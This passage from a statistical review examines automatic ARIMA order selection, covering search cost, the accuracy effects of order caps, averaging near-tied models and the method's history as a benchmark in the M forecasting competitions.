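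The time for one fit grows in proportion to the length of the series and to the square of the number of coefficients, so a model with eight coefficients should take about 16 times as long as one with two. An automatic search over the same electricity data took about ten minutes once the series reached 1,000 hourly values, only six weeks of data. A forecaster who wants to try higher orders on hourly data therefore has to save time elsewhere, usually by using a shorter history.

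### Shortening the history

Cheng and colleagues also tested this by increasing the number of recent points available to the trend model from 128 to 2,048. MASE improved by 1.86% and training time rose by around 58%. The default is 1,024 points. The seasonal and holiday steps still use the full series, because they take little time and a yearly pattern in daily data cannot be detected from less than a year of observations.

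Both percentages probably understate the effect on the series that the limit shortens. Nine of the 42 datasets are quarterly or yearly, and a limit of 128 points shortens a quarterly series only if it covers more than 32 years. A monthly series would need about 170 years of data to reach 2,048 points. The two settings are therefore equivalent for many series, and the gain and the extra time must come mainly from hourly, daily and long weekly data.

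The averaging also makes the 1.86% gain sensitive to results on single datasets. Cheng and colleagues take a geometric mean across datasets, so the sunspot record, a single series, counts as much as a dataset of 145,063 weekly web traffic series. Halving the error on one dataset alone would improve the mean by about 1.6%. The gain could therefore reflect a modest improvement on many datasets or a large one on very few.

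For their largest run, they cut the history to 32 points and forecast 100 million series in 1.5 hours with 5,000 of BigQuery's virtual compute units, or about 0.27 unit-seconds per series. They argue that the shorter history loses little accuracy. However, the 1.86% figure compares 128 points with 2,048, so it doesn't measure the effect of cutting to 32 points, a much shorter history that covers only about a month of daily data.

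auto.arima's `truncate` argument is milder than this. It shortens the history only for choosing the order, and only when approximate fitting is on. *Distributed ARIMA Models for Ultra-long Time Series* proposes a third approach that discards nothing. It cuts the series into consecutive pieces, runs auto.arima on each piece on a separate machine, rewrites the resulting models as long autoregressions and averages their coefficients, with more weight on the pieces that the models fit well. The reasoning is that the process behind a long series rarely stays the same for fourteen years, so a single model of all the data is the wrong target anyway. On the electricity data this method was faster than fitting one ARIMA model to everything and gave better forecasts, especially at long horizons.

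### Stepwise against exhaustive search

No published study seems to have compared stepwise with exhaustive search on a large collection while holding everything else fixed. The closest comparison comes from a University of Tartu entry in the M4 competition, described in *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition* (Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues, 2020). The entry included two versions of auto.arima, both fitted to M4's 4,227 daily series to forecast the next 14 days. The first used the stepwise search with approximate fitting and started from p = q = 0 instead of the default 2. The second used an exhaustive search with `max.order` raised to 8 and full maximum likelihood.

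The forecasts were scored by the competition's measure, the overall weighted average (OWA). OWA divides a method's MASE and symmetric percentage error by those of the naive forecast, then averages the two ratios. A value below 1 is therefore better than repeating the last observation.

| Type of series | Stepwise, approximate | Exhaustive, full likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic | 1.160 | 1.123 |
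| Microeconomic | 1.023 | 1.009 |
| Demographic | 1.142 | 1.144 |
| Industry | 1.016 | 1.031 |
| Finance | 1.052 | 1.035 |
| Other | 1.038 | 1.051 |
| All | 1.041 | 1.033 |

The exhaustive version was 0.8% better overall than the stepwise version, ahead in three categories and behind in three. Both were less accurate than the naive forecast. Ingel and colleagues' entry took the median of the forecasts from these two models and three other methods. They later found that using only one ARIMA model would have improved the combination's OWA from 0.995 to 0.980 with the stepwise version or 0.982 with the exhaustive one. Given the difference in computing time, they concluded that they should have kept only the stepwise version.

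The two versions differ in search method, fitting method and starting point, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The range of orders was probably almost the same. The daily series have no seasonal terms, and if p and q kept their default limits of 5, a cap of 8 on their sum allows 33 combinations, compared with 36 for the stepwise search. The comparison therefore mostly reflects how the software searches and scores models, and depends little on the range of orders. Ingel and colleagues found that 1,004 of the 4,227 series almost perfectly match a long stretch of another series or of themselves, so the results rest on fewer than 4,227 independent series.

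In the monthly study, each increase in the cap between K = 3 and K = 6 changed the chosen model for 41% to 55% of the series, yet average MASE never changed by more than 0.003. Even if the stepwise search missed the lowest AICc on half of all series, its average accuracy would probably differ from that of an exhaustive search by a similarly small amount. A miss could make a forecast better or worse, since the model with the lowest AICc does not always forecast best. This is an inference from a different experiment, and it applies only to averages. A local minimum can still matter for a single important series, which is presumably why R Documentation suggests turning the shortcuts off in that case.

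None of these studies varied the model limit, `nmodels`, and its default of 94 seems to have no published test. A forecaster could measure the limit's effect by running the same monthly series with limits of, say, 20, 50 and 94 models and comparing computing time and MASE.

### Stopping the optimiser early

*Merlion*, a time series library from Salesforce (Bhatnagar, Kassianik and colleagues, 2021), saves time when fitting each model's coefficients. It chooses the differences and searches for p, q, P and Q much as auto.arima does, but it can first run only a few optimiser steps for each candidate. It then continues fitting the candidates that look good so far until they converge, and picks the one with the lowest AIC.

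The second stage matters because an unfinished fit always has a lower likelihood than the finished one, so its AIC is too high. Near the best coefficient, −2 log L rises with the square of the distance in standard errors. Stopping half a standard error short makes the AIC 0.25 too high, which rarely matters, but stopping two standard errors short makes it 4 points too high, the same as the AIC penalty for two extra parameters. Models with many coefficients usually need more steps, so a strict cap on steps without a second stage would act as an additional penalty on large models.

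auto.arima's final refit is a weaker safeguard, because it doesn't compare the candidates again as Merlion does. Two models as close as those in Scrucca's GNP example would get a fair comparison under Merlion's rule, provided that both made the shortlist.

No study seems to have tested how much accuracy ARIMA models lose when the number of iterations is capped. Petropoulos and colleagues cite an earlier study by Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos of simple exponential smoothing, whose forecasts are the same as those of an ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant. In that study, a suboptimal search for the smoothing parameter took less computation and gave forecasts whose average accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the full search. Stopping early is riskier for a seasonal ARIMA model, which may have six or more coefficients to find instead of one, with terms that nearly cancel each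 other.

### A budget for 100,000 series

Petropoulos and colleagues measured 0.144 seconds per series for an exhaustive search at K = 2. At that speed, a firm forecasting 100,000 series each month would use 14,400 seconds, or four hours, of computing time on one processor core. At $0.05 per hour, which Petropoulos and colleagues take as a typical price for cloud computing on one core, the run would cost 20 cents.

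| K | MASE | Core-hours | Cost at $0.05 an hour | Time on a six-core desktop | Cores needed to finish in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.938 | 4 | $0.20 | 40 minutes | 1 |
| 4 | 0.931 | 119 | $5.95 | 20 hours | 15 |
| 8 | 0.941 | 7,093 | $355 | 49 days | 887 |

The six-core desktop corresponds to their machine, an Intel i7-8700, which processed one series per core. Faster software would shorten the times in every row, but they expect the ratios between times under different caps to stay much the same.

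K = 8 is not worth using, since it costs 60 times as much as K = 4 and forecasts slightly worse. The choice between K = 2 and K = 4 depends on scale. For 100,000 series, K = 4 costs $5.75 more per run than K = 2, which almost any firm would pay for a 0.7% lower MASE. For the one billion combinations of product and store in Petropoulos and colleagues' Walmart example, K = 2 would cost $2,000 per run and K = 4 about $59,500, if each series took as long as a monthly one. With weekly runs, the difference comes to about $3 million a year. K = 3 would cost about $11,800 per run, and its MASE of 0.933 achieves 0.005 of the 0.007 reduction from K = 2 to K = 4.

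## Why a wider search can forecast worse

In the monthly study, raising the cap from 4 to 8 made the forecasts about 1% worse. On paper that shouldn't happen:

1. Adding candidates to a search can never raise the lowest AICc that it finds.
2. A lower AICc means better expected forecasts.
3. A wider search should therefore forecast at least as well as a narrower one.

The first premise holds for an exhaustive search, because every old candidate stays in the pool. It can fail for a stepwise search, because wider caps can lead the search to a different, worse local minimum. The monthly study searched exhaustively, so the second premise must be the one that fails. AICc estimates how well a model chosen in advance will forecast one step ahead if the process stays the same. But a search chooses its model after comparing AICc values on the data, and forecasters usually need forecasts more than one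 step ahead, for processes that change.

### Lucky candidates

On a long series, the drop in −2 log L from adding a needless coefficient follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a mean of 1. AIC adds the coefficient whenever the drop exceeds 2, which happens 15.7% of the time. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2015), in *Bridging AIC and BIC*, therefore treat AIC as a hypothesis test at the 15.7% level. BIC's level falls as the series gets longer, from 3.2% with 100 observations to 0.9% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 10,000. AICc's level is close to AIC's, at about 14% with 100 observations.

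The chance of at least one needless term rises with the number on offer. How fast it rises depends on whether the terms must enter in order, as in an autoregression where lag 3 comes only with lag 2, or can enter separately. If the improvements are independent of one another, the chances are:

| Needless terms on offer | AIC, in order | AIC, separately | BIC, in order | BIC, separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
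| 1 | 16% | 16% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 21% | 29% | 4% | 6% |
| 5 | 27% | 58% | 4% | 15% |
| 10 | 28% | 82% | 4% | 28% |

The BIC columns assume 100 observations. Ding and colleagues note that independence holds for successive needless lags in long series. It holds only roughly for ARMA models, because their autoregressive and moving average terms overlap. The auto.arima function falls between the two cases, because p, q, P and Q can each increase separately, but only one step at a time.

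The needless coefficients that AIC selects are also the ones that harm forecasts most. A needless coefficient improves the fit to past data only because its estimate differs from zero, and that same error makes forecasts of new data worse by the same amount on average. Needless coefficients that pass AIC's threshold improve the fit by 3.6 points on average. After the penalty of 2, the larger model looks 1.6 points better than the smaller one, but on new data it is 3.6 points worse.

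McLatchie, Alonzo Matamoros and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian order identification of ARMA models with projection predictive inference*, simulated 100 series of 500 values from each of several known processes. The orders auto.arima chose varied widely from one series to the next. For a series of 200 values from an autoregression whose coefficients faded out by lag 6, it chose four lags, although a model with two forecast almost as well.

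### When leaving a term out is better

Few real coefficients are exactly zero, so the useful comparison is between small and large ones. The table below uses the same long-series approximation as above to give the expected increase in squared one-step error from a single uncertain coefficient. The increase is in multiples of σ²/T, where σ² is the noise variance and T is the number of observations.

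| True coefficient, in standard errors | Always leave it out | Always include it | Let AIC decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1.27 |

If a term's true coefficient is one standard error from zero, letting AIC decide whether to include the term is worse than always including it or always leaving it out. An order cap leaves terms out regardless of the data, so it helps when the excluded coefficients are smaller than about one standard error and hurts when they are larger.

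The standard error of an autoregressive coefficient is roughly 1/√T for a series of T observations, so the best limit on the order depends on the length of the series. A coefficient of 0.1 is one standard error from zero with 100 observations and three with 900. In their simulations, Ing and Wei raised the limit from 7 for 60 observations to 31 for 1,000, about the square root of the length. auto.arima's default limit is 5 for all but very short series.

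### What knowing the true order is worth

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, measured selection error directly, in a simulation whose main purpose was to compare classical methods with Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3. They generated series from nine processes with known parameters:

- four ARIMA processes, one of them seasonal
- a seasonal exponential smoothing process
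- a slowly wandering level with one large jump
- growth that levels off
- demand with many zeros
- an autoregression with volatile spells.

Each process generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), for a total of 7,200, and every method forecast the next 12 values. AutoARIMA was the StatsForecast implementation in Python with default settings. It searches stepwise by AICc with the same order limits as R's version, except that the cap of 5 on the sum of the orders also applies to the stepwise search. It was given the true seasonal period but nothing else about the process.

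The processes, methods and tests were fixed before any forecasts were produced. An "oracle" ARIMA, which is given the true order and estimates only the coefficients, was added later. On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes with 24 observations, AutoARIMA's MASE was 9.9% to 13.9% higher than the oracle's. For the one-term autoregression with $\phi_1$ = 0.7, AutoARIMA's MASE was 1.485 and the oracle's was 1.351.

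Needless lags can't explain a gap that large. By the table above, one needless term with 24 observations adds about 2.4% of σ² to the squared error, which raises the absolute error by a little over 1%. AutoARIMA also has to choose d, and mistakes there increase the error more. The random walk forecast, the simplest forecast an unneeded difference can produce, had a MASE of 1.646 on the same series, 22% above the oracle. The 9.9% gap therefore probably comes from a mixture of unneeded differences, missing terms and needless terms, and a narrower search over p and q would remove only part of it.

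For longer series, AutoARIMA's own scores give an indirect guide:

| Process | 24 | 48 | 96 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(1,0,0), $\phi_1$ = 0.7 | 1.485 | 1.415 | 1.324 | 1.266 |
| ARIMA(1,0,1), $\phi_1$ = 0.6, $\theta_1$ = 0.4 | 1.708 | 1.575 | 1.517 | 1.374 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift, $\phi_1$ = 0.5, $\theta_1$ = 0.3 | 5.275 | 4.679 | 3.940 | 4.195 |

For the first process, a forecaster who knew the coefficients as well as the order would have a MASE of about 1.23 on a long series. At 200 observations, estimating the coefficients and choosing the order together raise AutoARIMA's MASE about 3% above that, which is no more than the standard error of its average score. Selection error on this process seems to fall from about 10% at 24 observations to a few percent at most by 200. The standard errors for the third process, around 0.2, are too large for a similar judgement.

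### One step ahead on a process that stays put

AICc scores one-step forecasts, while the monthly study scored forecasts up to 18 months ahead. Suppose a series follows a one-term autoregression with $\phi_1$ = 0.9, the coefficient is estimated as 0.95, and the latest value is 10 units above the mean. The forecast is 0.5 units too high for the next period and 2.6 units too high twelve periods ahead. On 100 observations, using 0.95 instead of 0.9 raises −2 log L by only about 1.3, so two candidates with nearly equal AICc can give substantially different forecasts a year ahead.

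The process that generates the data may also change. Suppose that successive changes in a firm's sales had a correlation of 0.3 over the last 100 months, and that a new ordering system then removes it. A coefficient for this correlation improves the fit to the old data by about 9 points and adds a penalty of about 2, so a search using AICc will almost certainly include it. Once the correlation disappears, the coefficient adds 9% to the squared error. The correlation was real, so nobody could have predicted this from a score computed on the old data. Petropoulos and colleagues argue along these lines that the best model of the past may not be the best for a future that differs from it.

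It is hard to tell how much each cause contributes. BIC and AICc gave very similar forecasting results in the monthly study. BIC admits far fewer needless terms, so it should have forecast clearly better if lucky candidates were the whole explanation. This points towards the other causes, but BIC also leaves out more of the useful small coefficients, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

### Hyndman's conjecture

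Rob Hyndman had proposed a similar explanation in a 2001 commentary, *its time to move from what to why*. He was addressing why exponential smoothing had forecast the seasonal series in the M3 competition better than ARIMA, although the ARIMA class contains many more seasonal models. As Hyndman and Khandakar summarize it, he speculated that the larger class makes forecasts worse by adding uncertainty, and that the few exponential smoothing models are rich enough for almost all business and economic series.

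The annual M3 results fit the conjecture well. ARIMA did better than exponential smoothing on these series, which need no seasonal terms and so leave far fewer ARIMA orders to choose from. But the two families differ in more than size. Some exponential smoothing models have seasonal swings that grow with the level of the series, and these have no ARIMA equivalent. That may have helped exponential smoothing on the seasonal series, whatever the number of candidates. The comparison also predates auto.arima, so a different procedure chose the ARIMA models. The study of order caps is a cleaner test because it varied only the size of the pool, and it found a small loss in the direction Hyndman expected.

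### When a tight cap misses real structure

Leaving out a needed term can increase forecast error far more than including an unnecessary one. One process in the simulation by Ebrahim and colleagues was a seasonal ARIMA(1,0,0)(1,1,0)12. With 24 observations, AutoARIMA fitted a seasonal model to none of the 200 series, and its MASE was 2.284, compared with 1.029 for the seasonal naive forecast and 2.866 for R's auto.arima. With 48 observations, AutoARIMA fitted a seasonal model to every series and its MASE fell to 1.014. The rule that excludes seasonal terms on very short series in effect caps the number of those terms at zero, and here it more than doubled the error.

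Hourly data have the same problem at longer lags. Peterson and Cavanaugh (2022) point out in *Fast, effective, and coherent time series modeling using the sparsity-ranked lasso* that an hourly series may depend on its values 24 hours, 168 hours (a week) and about 730 hours (a month) earlier, as well as on multiples and neighbours of those lags. With a seasonal period of 24, auto.arima's autoregressive terms reach back at most 53 hours by default.

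Their alternative includes every lag up to a high maximum but restrains the coefficients. It minimizes

$$\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j |\beta_j|$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the model's one-step prediction and $\beta_j$ the coefficient on lag j. The second sum pulls every coefficient towards zero and sets many to exactly zero. The weights $w_j$ are larger for lags that the forecaster considers less plausible, usually distant ones that don't match a seasonal period. On hourly arrivals at the emergency room of the University of Iowa's hospital, this method was considerably faster than the alternatives and generally more accurate. A wide range of lags is therefore not harmful in itself. The cost in an ARIMA search comes from estimating each chosen coefficient at full size, as if nobody had searched for it.

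### Averaging over near-tied models

When several models have almost the same score, a forecaster can average their forecasts instead of picking one. The usual weights come from the scores themselves:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\Delta_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/2}}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between model i's AIC or AICc and the lowest in the set. A model 2 points behind gets 37% of the leader's weight, and one 10 points behind gets less than 1%.

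The two leading models in Scrucca's GNP example differed in BIC by only 0.007, so choosing between them by BIC was nearly arbitrary. Using BIC instead of AIC in the weight formula gives them almost equal weights. With AICc, ARIMA(2,2,1) gets 84% of the weight and ARIMA(1,2,1) gets 16%. With either set of weights, a small revision to the data would change the averaged forecast slightly, whereas if one model were chosen, the same revision could switch the forecast to the other model's.

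Averaging also reduces the loss from uncertain terms, most of all when the models' AIC scores are nearly tied. For the single coefficient in the earlier table, weighting the models with and without it gives an expected loss of 0.38 when the true value is zero, compared with 0.57 for letting AIC decide. When the true value is one standard error from zero, the losses are 0.82 and 1.20, and at two they are 1.46 and 1.64. At three standard errors averaging is worse, 1.48 against 1.27, because it still puts some weight on a model that is clearly too small.

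*On the asymptotic distribution of model averaging based on information criterion* (2019) proves that the AIC weight on models that are too small shrinks exponentially toward zero as the series grows. Models with needless terms keep a random share of the weight however long the series is, so averaging reduces the 16% problem but doesn't remove it.

McLatchie and colleagues instead start by fitting one large model, usually with five terms of each kind, using prior distributions that restrain the coefficients. They then look for the smallest model that can reproduce its predictions, rather than the one that best fits the noisy data. The orders this method chose varied much less than auto.arima's. On twelve real series, they scored each model by the probability it assigned to each observation when that observation was left out. Their method was clearly better on three series, where it chose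 more terms than auto.arima (five against one, three against two, and seven against three), and about level on the other nine. They had refitted auto.arima's chosen orders with the same prior distributions, so the advantage came from the choice of order, and auto.arima had probably chosen too few terms for these three series. However, leaving out single observations is an easier test than forecasting the future, and the method takes much more computing time.

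### Combining different methods

ARIMA models with similar scores often make similar mistakes, so averaging them has limited benefit. Combining ARIMA with other methods brings in errors that are less alike. If sales are 100 and two methods forecast 96 and 108, their absolute errors are 4 and 8, but their average, 102, misses by only 2. If both forecasts are too high, the average misses by exactly the mean of the two errors. The absolute error of an average therefore never exceeds the average of the individual forecasts' absolute errors, though it can exceed the best forecast's. *Explaining the Results of the M3 Forecasting Competition* (2001) recommended combining methods in this way, along with using simpler methods.

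Ebrahim and colleagues tested an equal-weight average of AutoARIMA, automatically chosen exponential smoothing, and Theta, the simple method that won the M3 competition. They forecast the official 18-month test period of 1,000 monthly M4 series and repeated the test with shortened histories.

| History used | MASE, AutoARIMA | MASE, combination | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 24 months | 1.175 | 1.096 | 6.7% |
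| Last 48 months | 1.019 | 0.955 | 6.3% |
| Last 96 months | 0.979 | 0.947 | 3.3% |
| Full (median 281 months) | 0.939 | 0.929 | 1.1% |

The gain is largest on short histories, where selection error is also largest, and nearly vanishes on long ones. The combination also adds little computing time, since Theta and exponential smoothing together took about 0.12 seconds per series in the study, compared with 2.4 seconds for AutoARIMA.

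An equal-weight average offers little protection against one very inaccurate forecast. On the simulated seasonal ARIMA process with 200 observations, the seasonal pattern drifts over time, while Theta assumes a fixed one. Theta's MASE was 4.155, which raised the combination's MASE to 1.700, compared with 0.886 for AutoARIMA alone. Taking the median of the three forecasts limits the effect of a single extreme one, but its average MASE across all the simulated processes and lengths was 1.712, slightly worse than the mean's 1.656.

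## How automatic ARIMA became a standard reference method

Forecasters have known for fifty years that averaging the forecasts of several methods tends to beat the individual methods, but some prominent statisticians did not believe it at first. Paul Newbold and Clive Granger presented this result, from a study of 106 series, to the Royal Statistical Society in 1974. Maurice Priestley replied that combining could help only if the Box-Jenkins model was inadequate, because an adequate model's forecast would already be optimal. Gwilym Jenkins defended human modelling against automatic procedures, saying that "model building is best done by the human brain". Hyndman recounts the exchange in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* and adds that later history proved Jenkins wrong wherever there was enough data.

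### Hand-built ARIMA against simple smoothing

ARIMA's record on business data was already poor. In *Empirical Comparison of Models for Short Range Forecasting*, which covered 63 monthly sales series, even the best of ten Box-Jenkins models had errors about as large as those of exponential smoothing, or larger. Makridakis and Hibon (1979), in *Accuracy of Forecasting*, then compared a longer list of methods on 111 series, including Naive 2, which removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020), in *The M4 competition*, report that Naive 2 beat the Box-Jenkins method by 1.4 on mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average error as a percentage of the actual value, and that simple exponential smoothing beat it by 2.61. They write these gaps as percentages but probably mean percentage points, since the "1%" gap they give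 for the M3 competition is the difference between scores of 14.01 and 13.01.

Critics blamed the modellers for Box-Jenkins's poor results. Chris Chatfield found it hard to believe that the method, properly applied, could be worse than so many simple ones, and suspected that Makridakis and Hibon were "more at home with simple procedures". The charge was hard to refute because a hand-built ARIMA forecast depended on who built the model.

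In the first M competition, specialists in each method produced the forecasts. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the results, comparing 24 methods on up to 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly series. Box-Jenkins modelling took more than an hour per series, so the organisers allowed its specialists to forecast only 111 series, every ninth one in the collection. Forecasting all 1,001 would have taken about 25 working weeks. Nearly all the other methods ran with no human involvement.

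On those 111 series, the average rank of Box-Jenkins among the 24 methods was 0.09 places worse than that of simple exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data, well short of the 0.36 places needed for significance at the 1% level. Box-Jenkins ranked 1.13 places better on yearly series, just short of the 1.27 needed there, and 0.06 places worse on monthly series. Overall, the two methods performed about equally well, but Box-Jenkins took far more work. Makridakis and colleagues suggested that sophisticated methods gain nothing over simple ones when a series contains a lot of randomness, as monthly and company data do.

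Hyndman credits the competition with turning researchers' attention from the mathematical properties of models to their forecasts, and with making them think about automation.

### M3: the commercial programs

*The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) reported the next large contest, in which the ARIMA entries were automatic. The main score was the symmetric MAPE (sMAPE), which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. If a forecast is 90 and the actual value is 100, the sMAPE is 10/95, or 10.5%. Hyndman later recomputed the scores of the leading and commercial entries and added R's automatic methods, including its automatic exponential smoothing method, ETS.

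| Method | sMAPE, as published | sMAPE, recomputed | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 13.01 | 12.76 | 1.39 |
| Forecast Pro | 13.19 | 13.06 | 1.47 |
| ForecastX | 13.49 | 13.09 | 1.42 |
| B-J automatic | 14.01 | 13.72 | 1.54 |
| Autobox, best of three entries | 14.41 | 13.82 | 1.51 |
| ETS in R | – | 13.07 | 1.43 |
| auto.arima in R | – | 13.57 | 1.45 |
| Average of ETS and auto.arima | – | 12.77 | 1.40 |

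Forecast Pro's makers produced the "B-J automatic" forecasts by restricting the program to ARIMA models. The unrestricted program could also choose exponential smoothing. The restriction raised the published sMAPE by 6%, from 13.19 to 14.01. Autobox had three entries, which competitions normally forbid because one of several may do well by luck. Even so, all three had a higher published sMAPE than B-J automatic.

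Counting the two other Autobox entries, auto.arima ranks sixth of ten on recomputed sMAPE and fifth on MASE. It is slightly more accurate than the commercial ARIMA programs but less accurate than Theta. Averaging its forecasts with those from ETS makes them nearly as accurate as Theta's. Hyndman ran this test after the M3 data had been public for years, so it was not blind.

### M4 and M5: automatic ARIMA as the organisers' yardstick

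M4 was much larger, with 100,000 series and 61 methods, and it scored prediction intervals as well as point forecasts (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M4 Competition*). The organisers ran automatic ARIMA and ETS themselves as benchmarks. In *Forecasting in social settings*, Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) then applied the same R software to the data from all three competitions. They also included FFORMA, a learned combination of standard methods that had come second in M4.

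| Method | M1 MAPE | M1 MASE | M3 MAPE | M3 MASE | M4 MAPE | M4 MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | 15.9 | 1.28 | 18.4 | 1.11 | 14.3 | 1.17 |
| Average of ETS and auto.arima | 17.4 | 1.32 | 18.7 | 1.13 | 14.9 | 1.22 |
| ETS | 17.7 | 1.35 | 18.7 | 1.16 | 15.6 | 1.27 |
| auto.arima | 18.9 | 1.38 | 19.8 | 1.18 | 15.2 | 1.24 |
| Theta | 20.3 | 1.41 | 17.9 | 1.16 | 14.7 | 1.30 |
| Simple smoothing, seasonally adjusted | 17.0 | 1.46 | 19.2 | 1.31 | 15.2 | 1.41 |
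| Naive 2 | 17.7 | 1.52 | 22.3 | 1.40 | 16.0 | 1.44 |

auto.arima ranks fourth of eight methods, including the plain naive forecast, on MASE for M1, fifth for M3 and third for M4. Its M4 averages give an OWA, the competition's own measure, of about 0.90, so its errors were about 10% smaller than those of Naive 2.

The M3 scores here are lower than in Hyndman's table. For auto.arima, the MASE is 1.18 here and 1.45 there. Most of the difference comes from the averaging. Hyndman first averaged the errors within each series, so every series counted equally. Makridakis and colleagues averaged over all forecasts, which gives monthly series more weight because each has 18 forecasts, compared with six for a yearly series. Monthly series make up 48% of the M3 collection by the count of the International Institute of Forecasters, but they supply about 69% of the forecasts. MASE scores from different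 papers can be compared only if the papers averaged in the same way.

The choice of error measure also affects the old dispute over whether ARIMA models are more accurate than simple methods. On the M1 data, today's auto.arima is still less accurate than Naive 2 by the competition's original measure, MAPE (18.9 against 17.7), as hand-built models were in 1979. By MASE it is clearly more accurate (1.38 against 1.52). MAPE penalizes forecasts that are too high far more than forecasts that are too low. A forecast of 30 for an actual value of 10 is a 200% error, while a forecast of 10 for an actual value of 30 is a 67% error. A few series with low actual values can therefore dominate the average.

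Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos write that the 2008 algorithm made ARIMA competitive with exponential smoothing and sometimes better. Their scores support this, although auto.arima is ahead of ETS only on M4. In the same issue of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Makridakis and Petropoulos report Michael Gilliland's much harsher view that, after forty years of evidence against ARIMA models, it was time for their "death knell". That goes too far, because on MASE auto.arima's errors were 9% to 16% smaller than those of Naive 2 in the three collections and 6% to 8% larger than FFORMA's. Automatic ARIMA was also one of the four automatic methods whose median placed sixth for point forecasts in M4.

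In the M5 competition of 2020, entrants forecast daily sales in Walmart stores and could use prices and promotions. The organisers again included ARIMA models among their benchmarks, but M5 is weaker evidence than M3 and M4 about automatic ARIMA on ordinary business series. Many of the product-level series were mostly zeros, and ARIMA is poorly suited to such series. The leading entrants also trained their models on thousands of products at once. Petropoulos and colleagues note that a form of exponential smoothing was among the models that did exceptionally well on individual products.

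### Free software and ready-made data

Many researchers use auto.arima as their point of comparison because anyone with R can call it in one line, although it scored in the middle of the M3 rankings. Forecast Pro's unrestricted program did better, but few academics could run it.

The data also became easy to get. In 1982, a researcher who wanted the M competition series had to write to the nearest of three organisers and ask for a computer tape. The R package Mcomp now holds the M1 and M3 series, and M4comp2018 holds those of M4. Hyndman's rescoring of M3 is a short script that loops over the 3,003 series, fits ETS and auto.arima to each, and calculates three error measures. Anyone with a new method can add it to that comparison in an afternoon.

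The procedure then spread beyond R. The Python library pmdarima reproduced auto.arima, and StatsForecast followed with a much faster Python version. Google's BigQuery added a modified form that users can fit with a query. Machine learning researchers mostly work in Python, so the Python versions made automatic ARIMA accessible to the people who were proposing most of the new methods.

Reviewers and benchmark builders reinforced the habit of comparing new methods with automatic ARIMA. In his blog post *A forecast ensemble benchmark*, Hyndman lists the typical benchmarks as the naive and seasonal naive forecasts and automatically selected ETS and ARIMA models. He says he receives papers every week whose methods fail to beat even the simplest of these, and that he rejects them without review. The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) published ARIMA scores alongside its datasets, so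 researchers could compare their methods with ARIMA without fitting it themselves. Ebrahim and colleagues note that GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, two collections built to test pretrained models, also include AutoARIMA, AutoETS and seasonal naive among their baselines.

### The case for it, and the objections

The argument for automatic ARIMA as a reference method rests on five premises, each partly true: it needs no judgement, others can reproduce it, it uses only the series itself, it gives prediction intervals, and it is hard enough to beat that doing so is evidence that another method forecasts well.

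Automatic selection settles the dispute of 1979. If auto.arima loses a comparison, nobody can blame the analyst's judgement, and a researcher can't quietly handicap it by choosing bad orders. The user still decides how much history to supply, whether to take logarithms and which seasonal period to set. In both pmdarima and StatsForecast the period defaults to 1, so a user who doesn't set it gets a model with no seasonal terms. A researcher may also spend weeks tuning a new method and run ARIMA once with these defaults. Ebrahim and colleagues mention criticism of pretrained-model studies for using under-tuned classical baselines, but defend the default settings in their own study as the comparison a practitioner faces.

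The first M competition explicitly required entries to be reproducible, and hand-built ARIMA met that requirement least well. Automatic ARIMA meets it only if a paper names the software, version and settings used. The information criterion and the seasonal test in R's auto.arima function have both changed since 2008, and the R and Python versions can give quite different forecasts on short seasonal series, so the function's name alone is not enough for another researcher to repeat the test.

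A method that uses only the series itself can't have learned from the test data, as a pretrained model might have. It also works on any collection, including one with a single series. But forecasters often have more information than the one series, and using it can improve accuracy a lot. On M4's 414 hourly series, the Monash archive gives a sMAPE of 11.68 for a pooled regression, which is a single autoregression fitted to all the series together, and 35.99 for an ARIMA model with sine and cosine terms for the seasons, fitted to each series separately. A new method trained on pooled data may therefore beat ARIMA because of the extra data and not because of its design. To check this, the researcher also needs a simple reference method that uses the same extra information.

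Theta and exponential smoothing also supply prediction intervals, and automatic ARIMA's are not good, so they are easy to improve on. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos applied R's automatic ETS and ARIMA procedures to the M1 and M3 data. Intervals that should have contained 95% of the actual values contained as few as 76.8% and never more than 95%, and ARIMA did particularly poorly. They blame uncertainty about the model and its coefficients, and the assumption of normal errors, which underestimates how often large errors occur. FFORMA's intervals contained 94.5% of the actual values on average.

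The premise that automatic ARIMA is hard to beat has the most support, because many elaborate methods are less accurate. In a study of 1,045 monthly M3 series that Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos cite, the most accurate machine learning method was less accurate than the least accurate statistical one, although some later methods have done better. But faster methods are often as accurate as automatic ARIMA. ETS was ahead of auto.arima on M1 and M3, and Theta was ahead on M3. The plain average of ETS and auto.arima beat auto.arima in all three collections on all three measures, including sMAPE. The average needs both models, so it saves no time, but Theta and ETS alone take a small fraction of ARIMA's computing time. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that when two methods are equally accurate on average, a forecaster should choose the one that needs fewer resources.

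Frequency matters as well. These are the Monash archive's average sMAPE scores on the M4 data, where a dash means that the archive has no score:

| M4 series | Simple smoothing | Theta | ETS | ARIMA | Pooled regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 16.40 | 14.56 | 15.36 | 16.03 | 14.53 |
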